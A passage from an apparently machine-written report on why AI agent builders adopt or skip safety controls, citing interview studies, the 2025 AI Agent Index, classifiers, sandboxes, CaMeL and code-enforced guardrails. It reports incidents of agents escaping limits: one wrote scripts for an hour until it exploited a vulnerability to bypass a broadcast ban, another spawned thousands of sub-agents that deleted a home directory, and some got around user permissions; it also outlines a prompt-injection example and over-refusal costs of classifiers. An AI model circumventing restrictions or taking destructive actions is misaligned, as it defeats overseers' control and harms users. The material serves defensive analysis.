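| Controls are themselves inconsistent | 17 |
| The risk seems to belong to somebody else | 15 |
| Mature controls do not exist yet | 13 |
| Controls reduce the agent's performance | 12 |
| Safety work competes with business priorities | 10 |
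| There is no good way to assess the risk | 10 |
| There is too little time | 9 |

After release, developers still have to maintain the rules for each tool and respond to new prompt injections, which are instructions that attackers hide in text the agent will read.

As in the interviews about deductive verification, these counts don't measure prevalence, because a developer who didn't mention engineering cost may still have faced it. The interviewer asked about challenges and trade-offs for every control, which probably made costs come up more often. Fifteen people brought up who was responsible for a risk, which is more striking because the interview guide had no direct question about it. The guide also didn't ask whether colleagues used a control or managers expected it, so the study provides little evidence on two of the strongest predictors in Witschey and colleagues' survey.

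When developers explained their rankings, 14 considered how well the agent did its task, 13 whether people would use it, and 12 how bad a failure in production would be. Eleven considered regulatory compliance, including the European Union's AI Act and data protection law. Developers paid less attention to wider harms such as job losses. This fits the argument that market pressure favours methods that prevent everyday failures over methods that protect outsiders.

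Developers sometimes ranked a risk higher because they did not know how to control it. One prioritized leaks of proprietary data because agents can leak information in many unpredictable ways and nobody fully understands how to stop it. Another was less worried about faulty tool calls because the team had already applied a standard technique and larger models rarely made the mistake. The rankings therefore seem to reflect how worried developers remain after their team has taken the easy measures. A researcher who used them to measure adoption might wrongly conclude that teams prefer difficult controls.

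IBM is probably not a typical company, since it had an AI ethics board and internal tools for governing AI. The researchers also recruited only developers who had already worked on risks. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no documented guardrails for nine of 30 deployed agents.

### Controls that make an agent less useful

Many of the controls at IBM took away some of the freedom that made the product an agent. Fifteen developers limited how far the agent could adapt, for example by fixing its sequence of actions or the form of its answers. Eight restricted its tools, seven required people to confirm or revise its actions, and five gave it easier tasks. One team had replaced a fully adaptable agent with a predefined workflow. Another developer said of the agent's tools that "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

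This is an alignment tax that reduces the benefit customers buy the product for. Suppose the refund agent saves an employee six minutes per request. If the employee must spend two minutes checking each refund before approving it, the saving falls to four minutes. If a proper check takes six minutes, the agent saves no time. An employee who approves each refund within ten seconds keeps nearly all of the saving, but can't have checked much.

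Some controls limit agents much less. One IBM team prevented its agent from combining a confidential sales database with Google Search, but still let it use either one separately. Other teams gave the agent only the permissions of the person using it, or made its actions reversible. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) acknowledges the common objection that guardrails constrain agents too much. It recommends rules like those software engineers already use, such as checking that certain conditions hold before a tool runs.

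Seventeen of the IBM developers raised the problem that many controls use a second AI model to check the first, and the second model can make mistakes too. One described this as adding "another point of failure". Written instructions are no more dependable, since an agent may not follow them. Rules written in code also avoid these problems, because a line of code that rejects refunds above 200 dollars gives the same result every time.

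*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (Lyu, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people at 12 organisations who build agents for software engineering, held between February and May 2026, and a later survey of 80 others. In one incident the builders described, an agent that was not allowed to broadcast messages spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it found a vulnerability and got around the restriction. In another, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. About 81% of survey respondents rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits outside the written instructions, for example by intercepting tool calls or requiring a person's authorisation.

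Even so, some of these builders resisted safeguards that might reduce performance. One said that everybody knew the danger, but "for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed". This is one person's description, but it fits the finding that concern about security weakly predicted the use of security tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also names trade-offs between capability and security as a cause of agent incidents.

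### Why deployed agents are simple

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, studied agents that already had real users. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and collected 306 survey responses, of which 86 were about systems in production or a pilot phase. Respondents could skip any question, so the main figures have different bases:

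| Finding | Share | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes | 68% | 60 survey answers |
| The team uses an off-the-shelf model without training it further | 70% | 20 case studies |
| People evaluate the agent's outputs | 74% | 31 survey answers |

Even in a random sample, 74% of 31 answers would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The researchers recruited people through their professional networks, an online course and events about agents, so this sample wasn't random. Pan and colleagues advise against treating the results as fixed estimates of prevalence.

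Step limits make sense if errors accumulate. If each step has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, an agent completes ten steps without an error 82% of the time but 50 steps only 36% of the time. A person who checks the work every ten steps can catch an early error before it spoils the rest of the task. Sixteen of the 20 teams also used structured workflows. For example, an AI agent for insurance always looked up the customer's coverage, then reviewed whether the treatment was medically necessary, then identified risks.

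The teams chose simple designs mainly for reliability, but these designs also limit harm. Interviewed teams said they put quality and correctness before security and handled security largely by restricting what the agent could do. Six let their agents read information but not change anything. One of these agents diagnosed faults in running systems and proposed a plan, which a human engineer carried out. Three teams ran agents in a sandbox, a separate environment where mistakes could not affect live systems. One team hid its production tools behind a limited interface. Another gave the agent its user's permissions, but found that the agent could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting settings.

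Limiting an agent to read-only access requires little separate spending on security, which probably helps explain why this control is popular. The protection disappears if the team later lets the agent make changes. About half of the deployed agents in the survey mainly served the company's own employees, who could catch mistakes before they reached customers. Teams that relied on employees to catch mistakes would need other controls before offering the same agent to the public.

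Delay doesn't seem to be a major obstacle for most deployed agents. Of 53 respondents, 66% could accept response times of minutes or longer, so a guardrail that adds a few seconds should be acceptable. Voice agents are an exception because they have to keep up with conversation. The time employees spend on approvals is a bigger obstacle, because interviewed teams commonly judged agents by how much time they saved. That measure includes time spent on approvals but not the harm they prevent.

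The researchers looked only at agents that had reached users, so the results could mean either that builders simplify their agents before release or that ambitious agents fail before release and are missing from the sample. The ten-step figure may also be out of date. Models have improved a lot since 2025, and the agent with thousands of sub-agents was clearly not working within such a limit.

### When the supplier changes the model

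Product developers often build agents on a model that another company can replace. An agent may then start behaving differently even though its builders have not changed its code, instructions or tools, a problem Lyu and colleagues call "change nothing, change everything". Some teams in Pan and colleagues' study kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade would have broken their agents.

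New model releases give agent builders a strong reason to avoid extra training. Suppose a shop trains its model on 2,000 examples of refund requests that it should refuse. When the supplier releases a new model, the shop has to repeat the training and check the results, or stay with the old model. A check in the payment tool that blocks refunds above 200 dollars would keep working. Teams told Pan and colleagues that extra training took substantial work and did not hold up well when models changed, and 14 of the 20 teams used models without it.

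But builders told Lyu and colleagues that workarounds for an old model's weaknesses could hold back a stronger one after an upgrade. For example, a rule that splits every task into tiny steps may become unnecessary, while the 200-dollar limit remains useful because it reflects the shop's policy rather than the model's ability.

After an upgrade, the team also needs to find out whether its safety controls still work. This is difficult without a set of test tasks with expected answers, which 15 of the 20 teams in Pan and colleagues' case studies did not have. Those teams relied on users' feedback, monitoring, or comparisons between versions in real use. One builder whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that the same agent could get different scores on two runs, so a worse score might be chance. Running the tests many times would help, but the builder considered it too expensive to run them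 after every change.

Model upgrades can also make controls seem less necessary. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* reports that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs that broke safety or security requirements from 52% to 20% on τ²-Bench, a set of customer-service tasks. A product developer might reasonably postpone a costly control if the next model is likely to fix much of the problem without it. But a 20% failure rate would still be far too high for an agent that handles money.

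Coverity's customers had a similar problem when a new version of the analyser reported more errors, and some never upgraded. But an old analyser remains usable for years, and upgrading it changes only the warnings. A new model can change everything the agent does, including how it responds to its controls.

### Concern and practice at each stage

In *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared what developers worry about with what they do. They interviewed 18 developers, surveyed 86 others and classified 874 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms. The participants built software on existing models, but they did not necessarily build agents.

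| Stage | Share who called a concern very or extremely important | Reported practice |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation and choice of model | Content of the data behind the model: 96% | 5 of 18 interviewees reviewed information about the model; 3 examined datasets |
| Development and testing | Content of the team's own training data: 97%; harmful or biased output: 78% | 14 interviewees tested the model's safety; 9 worked on data quality |
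| Deployment and maintenance | Malicious use: 87%; irresponsible or unintended use: 81% | 9 interviewees collected users' feedback on safety; 7 monitored inputs and outputs |

Gao and colleagues conclude that developers are concerned about safety but often do too little at the start. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. To keep the survey short, the researchers asked only about practices that at least half the interviewees had mentioned, which excluded every practice at the preparation stage. The evidence that developers do too little at that stage therefore comes entirely from what 18 interviewees happened to mention.

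In the same study, only three interviewees raised gaps in technical knowledge, but 86% of survey respondents agreed that these were a challenge. Two interviewees mentioned a lack of monitoring systems, and 85% of respondents agreed that this was a challenge. The survey figures may be too high, because people tend to agree with plausible statements, but the interview counts clearly can't be used to estimate how common a problem is.

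The survey scored practices on a four-point scale, from not doing something at all to treating it as a critical task. Scores ranged only from 2.86 for collecting users' feedback to 3.25 for ensuring data quality. These differences are too small to show that developers neglect a whole stage.

The incidents look quite different from the developers' concerns. Half of the incidents (440) involved unreliable models, and 31% (270) involved irresponsible or unintended use, which survey respondents had rated the least important of the eight concerns. Only four incidents involved the data behind a pre-trained model, although nearly all respondents considered that data important. An incident could belong to several categories.

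The incident database doesn't show that developers worry about the wrong things, because members of the public can see a wrong answer but not the faulty training data that may have caused it. The incidents also came from products that these developers didn't build. The developers said they often tested their models, but the database doesn't show whether the products that failed had been tested in similar ways.

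Of the challenges in the survey, trade-offs between performance and safety received the least support, with 64% agreeing and 14% disagreeing, which seems to conflict with the interviews at IBM. The findings may differ because filtering a chatbot's answers leaves most of its value intact, whereas taking away an agent's tools can defeat its purpose. This explanation is tentative because the two studies also differed in their participants and questions.

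### Risks that seem to belong to somebody else

A single wrong refund may involve the model's supplier, the team behind the payment tool, the team that wrote the agent's instructions and the employee who approved the payment. Of the 35 IBM developers, 15 said they had limited responsibility for some risks, either because another team had built the component or because the risk was outside their role. One, whose agent was used in finance, saw himself as "the tech guy" and considered regulatory matters the organisation's responsibility.

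Even developers who want to remove a risk may be unable to. One team's agent depended on a tool with a security flaw, but fixing it was not a priority for the team that owned the tool. The agent's developers had to find a workaround. Both teams worked for the same company, so a manager could presumably have settled the matter.

Product developers also rely on their suppliers. Eight of the 18 people Gao and colleagues interviewed trusted companies such as model suppliers to follow good safety practice. This is often sensible, but a supplier can't know what every customer will connect to its model, so the risks of combining the model with tools may go unmanaged.

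When responsibility is unclear, a disclaimer is an easy response. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees described disclaimers as a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures. An IBM developer who used one called it "a crappy solution" and said it amounted to giving up. Adding a disclaimer without changing how the agent works is close to symbolic adoption, although it may persuade some users to check the results.

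Clear authority can make the decision simpler. Another of Gao and colleagues' interviewees took questions about sensitive customer data to the legal or compliance team and stopped if they said no. One company's policy required developers to encrypt datasets before transferring them, while a small team relied on a spoken agreement not to take devices with sensitive data out of the office. Even written rules can be unclear. One developer had to follow a rule that banned "untrusted" outside software libraries without defining the term.

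### How people oversee coding agents

Many of these designs depend on people to catch an agent's mistakes. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that companies favour human approval because they have found it more reliable than the automated alternatives. However, human approval is less reliable when people pay less attention to what they are approving.

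Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents in their work. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and appeared in print in June 2026. These developers used agents and did not necessarily build them, but they do the checking that builders count on. They described four kinds of oversight:

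- setting limits before the agent starts, such as a list of files it must not delete;
- planning the task with the agent and dividing it into small parts;
- watching the agent while it works;
- reviewing the result afterwards.

The developers rarely watched agents at work, and most never deliberately read an agent's reasoning. The researchers suggest this was because the developers gave agents small tasks that were quick to finish and easy to review. If so, the habit could become more dangerous as people give agents longer tasks.

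Developers also took shortcuts when they reviewed results. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others skimmed the changes or relied on tests, which can easily miss a fault like the one in `limit_for`. Some trusted the agent more when they were working with unfamiliar technology, even though they were least able to notice a mistake there.

Developers put in more effort when a mistake would have worse consequences. One read and approved every line of serious software, partly because colleagues would rely on him to know how it worked. Another was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. This is a reasonable way to divide limited attention, as long as the prototype isn't later used as the product.

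The developers were experienced and mostly worked for well-resourced companies, and less experienced users may find reviewing harder. Pan and colleagues' figure of 74% for human evaluation therefore doesn't measure how much protection people provide. Even when a company requires approval for every action, employees' reviews could range from careful checks to automatic approval.

### Which barriers are new

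Most of the barriers that agent builders describe are familiar from older software methods, but agents make some of them worse.

| Barrier | In older software methods | Among agent builders |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and time | Proofs often bring little benefit until most of the money is gone | 22 of 35 at IBM raised engineering cost; 74% of Gao and colleagues' respondents agreed that money and time were short |
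| Expertise | Engineers lack training in specification and proof | 83% of Gao and colleagues' respondents agreed that they lacked people for the work |
| Defining correct behaviour | Teams have no requirements for single functions | 10 of 35 at IBM had trouble assessing risks |
| Responsibility | Old faults have no obvious owner | 15 of 35 at IBM said that some risks lay with other people |
| Unreliable checks | Analysers raise false alarms, and proofs can be unstable | 17 of 35 at IBM worried about inconsistent controls |
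| Lost usefulness | Checks slow down development, but the finished program usually does the same job | 12 of 35 at IBM described a loss of performance |
| Changes by a supplier | A new analyser can report more errors | A new model can change the agent's behaviour and break its controls |

The last two rows contain the clearest differences. Many controls on agents reduce what the product can do, whereas a static analyser doesn't make a finished program less capable, and a proof may even let engineers make it faster, as at Amazon. Software companies have also long depended on other people's components, but suppliers rarely replace a component with one that interprets the same instructions differently.

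Agent builders face a shortage of expertise, as engineers did with formal methods, but partly for a different reason. Formal methods had decades of textbooks and specialists that most engineers had never used, whereas nine IBM developers said work on agents was too new for their organisation to have established guidance or experienced people. Developers who use coding assistants have responded by inventing their own safeguards, such as restricting permissions or asking the AI whether any security concerns remain. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) found that these safeguards helped when developers applied them, but consistent use depended on each developer's initiative.

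If the two newer barriers matter as much as builders say, teams should be quicker to adopt controls in ordinary code that block a few dangerous actions than methods that require further training or restrict everything the agent does. Researchers could test this by recording which controls a group of teams use before a model upgrade and checking six months later which are still running. They would also need to ask why teams dropped the others, since the upgrade could have broken a control or made it unnecessary.

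## Safety measures found in deployed agents and what they cost

Companies that sell AI agents publish little about their safety methods, so outsiders can see only some of the ones they have adopted. The public record partly supports the idea that cheap methods spread first if they also improve the product. But Anthropic and OpenAI have put expensive checks on their models, and for most agents, developers don't document whether the agent tells people by default that it is an AI.

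### What companies disclose about 30 agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index*, published in February 2026, covers 30 agents on the market at the end of 2025. The researchers started with 95 candidates and kept general-purpose products that could take several actions on their own and either attracted a lot of public interest or came from a large or prominent company. Twelve are chat applications with tools, five mainly operate a browser or a device, and 13 are enterprise platforms that businesses use to build agents to automate their work.

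The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent, using public documents, demonstrations and replies from the companies. They did not test the agents' behaviour. Seven people did the coding, each taking certain fields for all the agents, and a second person checked every entry. They wrote "None found" when they found no information, and "None" only when they could confirm that a feature was absent.

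Eight of the fields concern safety, for a total of 240 entries. The researchers found no public information for 135 of these (56%), compared with 17% of all entries.

| Publicly documented | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A compliance standard, such as a security certificate | 25 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| A programme for reporting security flaws | 18 |
| A sandbox or virtual machine | 9 |
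| Built-in defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Results of the company's own safety tests | 5 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| Safety testing by a third party | 3 |

The researchers found no documented guardrails for nine of the 30 agents, but any of the nine may have undocumented ones. If the documents about the other 21 are accurate, the share of agents without guardrails could be from zero to 30%. For example, Perplexity has published research on preventing prompt injection, but the researchers found no sandbox or safety evaluation for its browser agent, Comet. Perplexity may have both and not have described them. On the other hand, a company with good safeguards could easily have mentioned them, because the companies had four weeks to correct their entries. The researchers received substantive comments on only four agents.

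The researchers recorded features of the agents but not of the models they run on. Nearly all the agents use GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an agent with no documented guardrails may still benefit from the model supplier's training and filters.

A system card is a report on the safety tests of a model or product. The four agents with their own cards are ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, all from companies that train their own models. These companies test for misuse and catastrophic risks, whereas enterprise platforms mostly treat safety as compliance and data security. Seven of the 13 platforms describe guardrails that customers can set up but do not describe a sandbox. HubSpot's platform, for example, requires approval for an agent's actions by default, but agents that start automatically can work in the background without approval.

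This divide is probably related to who reads the documents. Corporate buyers often ask for security certificates, and 25 of the 30 agents have some compliance standard. Few buyers are likely to ask for a test of the finished agent for misbehavior. If so, the companies are documenting what customers demand, and the table may reflect that demand as much as safety work. The table is also nearly a year old, and companies have since adopted several new measures, some of them after incidents.

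### How open-source builders test agents

Public code is a more direct record of what builders do. In *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, Hasan, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 39 frameworks for building agents and 439 applications that use them. They extracted about 127,000 tests and classified by hand random samples of 377 framework tests and 382 application tests.

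Agents are hard to test because the same request can produce different answers. A test that checks for the exact reply "Your refund has been approved" fails if the refund agent writes "We have approved your refund". A tool called DeepEval has a second AI model grade the answer against written criteria instead. Builders can also lower the agent's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is.

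| What the test does | Frameworks | Applications | Traditional software, from earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats a check with several inputs | 28.7% | 26.1% | 9.0% |
| Checks the response to errors or bad inputs | 27.4% | 22.9% | 8.1% |
| Checks that the output contains an expected item | 15.9% | 21.6% | 13.8% |
| Uses DeepEval | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Controls the temperature or a similar setting | 0.5% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

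Builders mostly adapted methods they already knew. To test a refund agent, for example, they might check only that the reply contains the word "refund". They very rarely used methods made for unpredictable output. DeepEval appeared in four of the 382 application tests, and temperature control in five tests across both samples.

These are shares of tests, and the share of projects that use a method could be much higher. A project with 990 ordinary tests and ten that use DeepEval would be using DeepEval regularly, but in only 1% of its tests. Ten applications supplied about 70% of the application tests. Only about 5% of the sampled tests tested the model directly, so most had little need for either method. Builders may also evaluate their agents' answers outside the test files that the researchers searched.

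Even so, builders do seem to neglect testing some parts of the agent. Only around 1% of the tests covered prompts, although a change of model can make an old prompt stop working. The sample also favors better-tested applications, because the researchers dropped those with fewer than two test files, which removed 705 of the 1,144 applications that had passed the earlier filters.

Hasan and colleagues suggest that builders may not know about the newer methods or may find them hard to learn, but they didn't ask any builders. Cost may also deter builders. Hasan and colleagues cite nearly $79 per 1,000 evaluations when a top reasoning model does the grading. A team that ran 500 of these evaluations on each of 20 changes a day would pay about $790 a day. Running the 500 once a night would cost about $40, which most companies could afford.

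Temperature control takes one line of code, so the effort required can't explain why it is rare. Its benefit is limited, because a model's answers can vary even at the lowest temperature. Many builders avoid this problem by replacing the model with a stand-in that always gives the same answer. Temperature control may be rare mainly because builders had this better option.

### Training on human feedback

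In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the original model to give answers that the second one scores highly. This makes harmful actions less likely but can't rule them out.

In 2022 OpenAI published how much computation it used to train InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model trained further on human feedback. For the largest version, with 175 billion parameters, the two main stages of extra training took less than 2% as much computation as GPT-3's original training. This comparison doesn't include the wages of the contractors, about 40 in all, whom OpenAI hired to write and rank answers.

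The training greatly improved the product. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times bigger. The training initially made the model worse at some standard language tests, but OpenAI reduced this loss by mixing in some of the original training data.

The 2% figure is a fair measure of how much compute the method required when companies were deciding whether to adopt it. It is no longer a good estimate for new models, because developers now use far more reinforcement learning, much of it to improve capability.

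Only model developers can apply RLHF to a closed model such as GPT or Claude. Product developers get a model already trained with RLHF when they choose a supplier, so a few decisions by model developers explain why nearly every agent in the Index has it. Counting each of those agents as a separate adopter would greatly exaggerate how many builders had weighed the method's drawbacks.

### Classifiers on inputs and outputs

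A classifier here is a separate model, or a small addition to the main one, that labels requests or answers as harmful or harmless. Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from a list of rules. The rules might allow help with chemistry homework but forbid instructions for making a chemical weapon.

In Anthropic's tests, the first version reduced the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone and led to about 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 real conversations (an increase of 0.38 percentage points). Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the added computation and refusals made the system less practical to deploy.

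Anthropic then made the system more accurate with a new classifier that read each answer together with the request, but this used about 50% more compute than the first system. To reduce the compute, Anthropic added a smaller classifier that read everything and passed only suspicious conversations to the larger one. Finally, it replaced the smaller classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers the main model has already produced while writing its answer.

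| Design | Extra computation | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First version | 23.7% | 1.9 |
| Classifier that reads request and answer together | About 36% | 0.9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | About 7% | 0.9 |
| Probe first, then probe and classifier together | About 1% | 0.5 |

Anthropic reported the first and last costs. The middle two are rough calculations from ratios in Cunningham et al., and the systems did not all protect the same model. Costs still clearly fell, but it is much less certain that security improved after the second design, because testers found only two, five and one serious weaknesses in the last three systems.

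The third design reduces the alignment tax by running the large classifier only on conversations that the small one flags as suspicious. The small classifier costs about a third as much as the large one and flags about 10% of the traffic, so checking a conversation costs on average about 1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43 times as much as it would if the large classifier checked everything. Newer models and better engineering provided the rest of the saving.

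Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. Later products use this design or something close to it. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a probe in Claude Opus 5 reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything it flags to a second check.

Besides requiring computation, safety measures can leave users with a less capable model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answer requests that a classifier flagged on certain topics, such as cybersecurity. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that it had set the classifiers to be cautious so that it could release Fable 5 quickly.

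Some users can be affected far more than the 5% average. In one independent test on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18%, but only 55.56% if refusals counted as failures (*Claude's Benchmark Problems*). Biologists and chemists presumably run into the classifiers far more often than people who use the model to write letters. An August update reduced the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

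Users also objected to Fable 5's hidden restrictions on work that could help develop frontier AI models. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make these restrictions visible, admitted it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and warned that false positives might increase while it refined the classifiers. Fable 5.1 blocked fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic still chose a wide safety margin because the new model was better at hacking.

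OpenAI has also accepted a large computing overhead for safety. It uses a reasoning model to check outputs against a written policy in systems that include GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. OpenAI says safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computation in some launches. If the other 84% went to running the product, the checks added up to about 19% to the computation it needed. That is close to the overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers, although the two companies may not have counted the same things.

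Product developers can install some of these checks themselves. OpenAI has released two gpt-oss-safeguard models that label content according to a policy the user writes. The *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* says that anyone can use them under the Apache 2.0 licence. Developers still need a clear policy and enough computing power to run the model. *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still outperform these models, but few small product teams are likely to have that many examples. Developers who use a closed model can't use a probe, because a probe has to read the model's internal activity.

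### Sandboxes and permission prompts

Coding agents run commands on a computer that may hold passwords or unfinished work. They often need both a sandbox, which limits the files they can change and the computers they can contact, and permission prompts, which make them wait for the user's approval.

Of the 30 agents in the Index, nine have a documented sandbox or virtual machine, and these are mainly developer tools and browser agents. Three agents ask for explicit approval before sensitive operations such as editing files or running commands, and four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as payments. Comet works on its own once the user gives it a task.

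A sandbox uses little computation, and ordinary operating systems already have the necessary features. The main drawback of permission prompts is the time they take from users, which a sandbox can reduce. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code, because the agent could act freely inside the limits. If a programmer gets 100 prompts a day and spends 15 seconds on each, an 84% cut would reduce the daily time from 25 minutes to four. The programmer might also read the remaining 16 prompts more carefully, which would reduce the automatic approval that developers described in interviews.

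In this case, the safer product is also more convenient, but the figure comes from the company that sells it. Sandboxes also suit some agents better than others. The refund agent needs access to the payment system to do its job, so a sandbox would not stop it from paying the wrong customer. This may partly explain why sandboxes are more common in coding tools than on enterprise platforms, where agents mostly work through connections to a company's own systems.

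### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection works because a model reads its user's instructions and an attacker's text in the same way. CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich proposed in 2025, separates the two. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads untrusted text, such as emails, but cannot use any tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of information came from, and uses that record to check every action against a security policy before taking it.

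Suppose an employee asks the refund agent to process a customer's email, and the email contains a hidden instruction to send $190 to a stranger's account. The first model has already written a plan to find the order number in the email, look up the order, and refund the card that paid for it, so the hidden instruction cannot add a step. At worst, it makes the second model return a false order number. If the plan did take an account number from the email, the policy could forbid payments to that account.

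With the CaMeL defence, an agent completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, compared with 84% without it. The defended agent also used nearly three times as many tokens, the units of text by which suppliers usually charge. If a request normally costs two cents, roughly four extra cents may not matter. The seven-point drop in completed tasks probably would, unless the agent handles something valuable enough to attract attackers.

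CaMeL also takes more skill to install than the other methods available to product developers. A developer has to redesign the agent around the two models and write policies for each tool. Stricter policies stop more attacks but interrupt users more. Seven agents in the Index document some defence against prompt injection, but the Index doesn't identify any of them as built on this separation. CaMeL was less than a year old when the researchers stopped collecting data, so it was too early to say that builders had rejected it.

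### Rules enforced in code

Symbolic guardrails are checks in ordinary code that enforce written rules, such as the refund agent's 200-dollar limit. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* examined how many rules code could enforce in the policies for an airline agent, a car's voice assistant and an assistant for medical records. After removing items that were not really rules for the agent, the researchers had 126 left. Code could enforce 93 of them (74%), and 88 of those needed only simple checks, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

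They then ran the agents with and without these checks:

| Agent and model | Runs that broke an enforceable rule, without checks | Tasks completed without checks | Tasks completed with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

With the checks in place, no run broke any of these rules, but this was guaranteed because the same code defined violations and blocked them. The agents also completed at least as many tasks with the checks as without them. The researchers think this is because a blocked agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can then try something else. The gains for the car and medical assistants are unlikely to be due to chance, but the airline agent's could be, since it was tested on only 50 tasks.

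This is good evidence that such checks needn't make an agent less useful, at least if the agent has a narrow job. It is weaker evidence that the checks are inexpensive. The researchers say most of them are, which is plausible, but they didn't report how many hours the work took. An AI model wrote the medical policy, so hospitals might want different rules. The remaining 26% of the rules include some important ones, such as not making things up.

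Any product developer who controls the agent's tools can add these checks, and the programming is routine. Writing down the rules is harder. Of 80 published benchmarks for agent safety and security, 68 had no rules or only vague goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Even the airline benchmark's tools lacked simple checks, so an agent could cancel a flight that had already taken place. Researchers who compete on such benchmarks have little reason to develop checks in code.

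It is unclear how widely companies use these checks. Eight agents in the Index limit what their tools may do, and several of the builders interviewed at IBM restricted their agents' tools or permissions. Many companies probably enforce similar rules through existing access controls, without considering them an AI safety method or mentioning them in safety documents.

### Do cheap and useful methods spread first?

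| Method | Measured cost | Skill needed | Value to the product | Who can install it | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Under 2% of original training computation for InstructGPT, plus wages | Machine-learning team and human raters | Large | Model developers | Nearly all major models |
| Classifiers | From 23.7% extra computation to about 1%; some harmless requests blocked | High to build, moderate to use a ready-made one | Small for most users, but may make a release possible | Model developers; product developers with open models | Anthropic's and OpenAI's main products |
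| Sandboxes and prompts | Little computation; users' time | Ordinary security engineering | Fewer interruptions with a sandbox | Any builder | 9 of 30 agents document a sandbox |
| CaMeL | Nearly three times the tokens; 77% of tasks completed, down from 84% | High | Negative, except where attacks are likely | Builders who can redesign the agent | Mostly research |
| Symbolic guardrails | No hours reported; mostly simple checks | Ordinary programming and precise rules | Neutral or positive in tests | Anyone who controls the tools | Unclear, partly because companies may not report them |

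RLHF and CaMeL fit the expected pattern best. RLHF cost little compared with the original training, made the product much better and was widely adopted. CaMeL makes the agent slower and less capable, and has mostly stayed in research. Sandboxes in coding agents fit the pattern fairly well. Symbolic guardrails should be common if the pattern holds, but the public evidence doesn't show whether they are.

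Comparing these five methods is more useful for finding exceptions to a rule about adoption than for establishing one. Five are too few, especially since they differ in cost, required skill, usefulness and age all at once. For example, RLHF could have spread because it was useful, because only a few companies had to adopt it, or because it had several more years to spread than CaMeL.

Classifiers are the clearest exception, because companies deployed them despite their high overhead. Anthropic started using them with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as part of the stronger protection that its policy requires for models that might help people make weapons. It did not publish the version with 1% overhead until January 2026. OpenAI likewise accepted overhead of up to 16% of total computation. Most customers gain nothing from a filter for questions about weapons, and some lose useful answers.

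The classifiers arguably helped the product, because without them the companies might not have released their strongest models at all. This is a reasonable account of Fable 5, which Anthropic said it released with cautious safeguards in order to release it quickly. The classifiers made the product worse than the same model without them, but better than no product. The comparison with no product applies only if something, such as the company's own policy, its lawyers or a regulator, would have stopped it from releasing an unprotected model. The classifiers' value to the product then depends on rules and commitments, so it can't separately explain why companies adopt them.

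Many builders have apparently not adopted some safety measures that take little work. An agent can tell people that it is an AI in a single line of text, yet 21 of the 30 agents in the Index have no documented default for doing so. Enterprise platforms mostly leave this to their customers. Only seven agents publish stable technical details that let a website recognise them, and six send details that make them look like an ordinary person's browser. Identifying an agent as an AI is easy to engineer but could lose its builder business, because websites might block the agent and some customers might prefer to talk to a person. By contrast, 20 of the agents support the Model Context Protocol, a recent standard for connecting models to tools, which probably took more work to adopt than a line of text but lets the agent do more.

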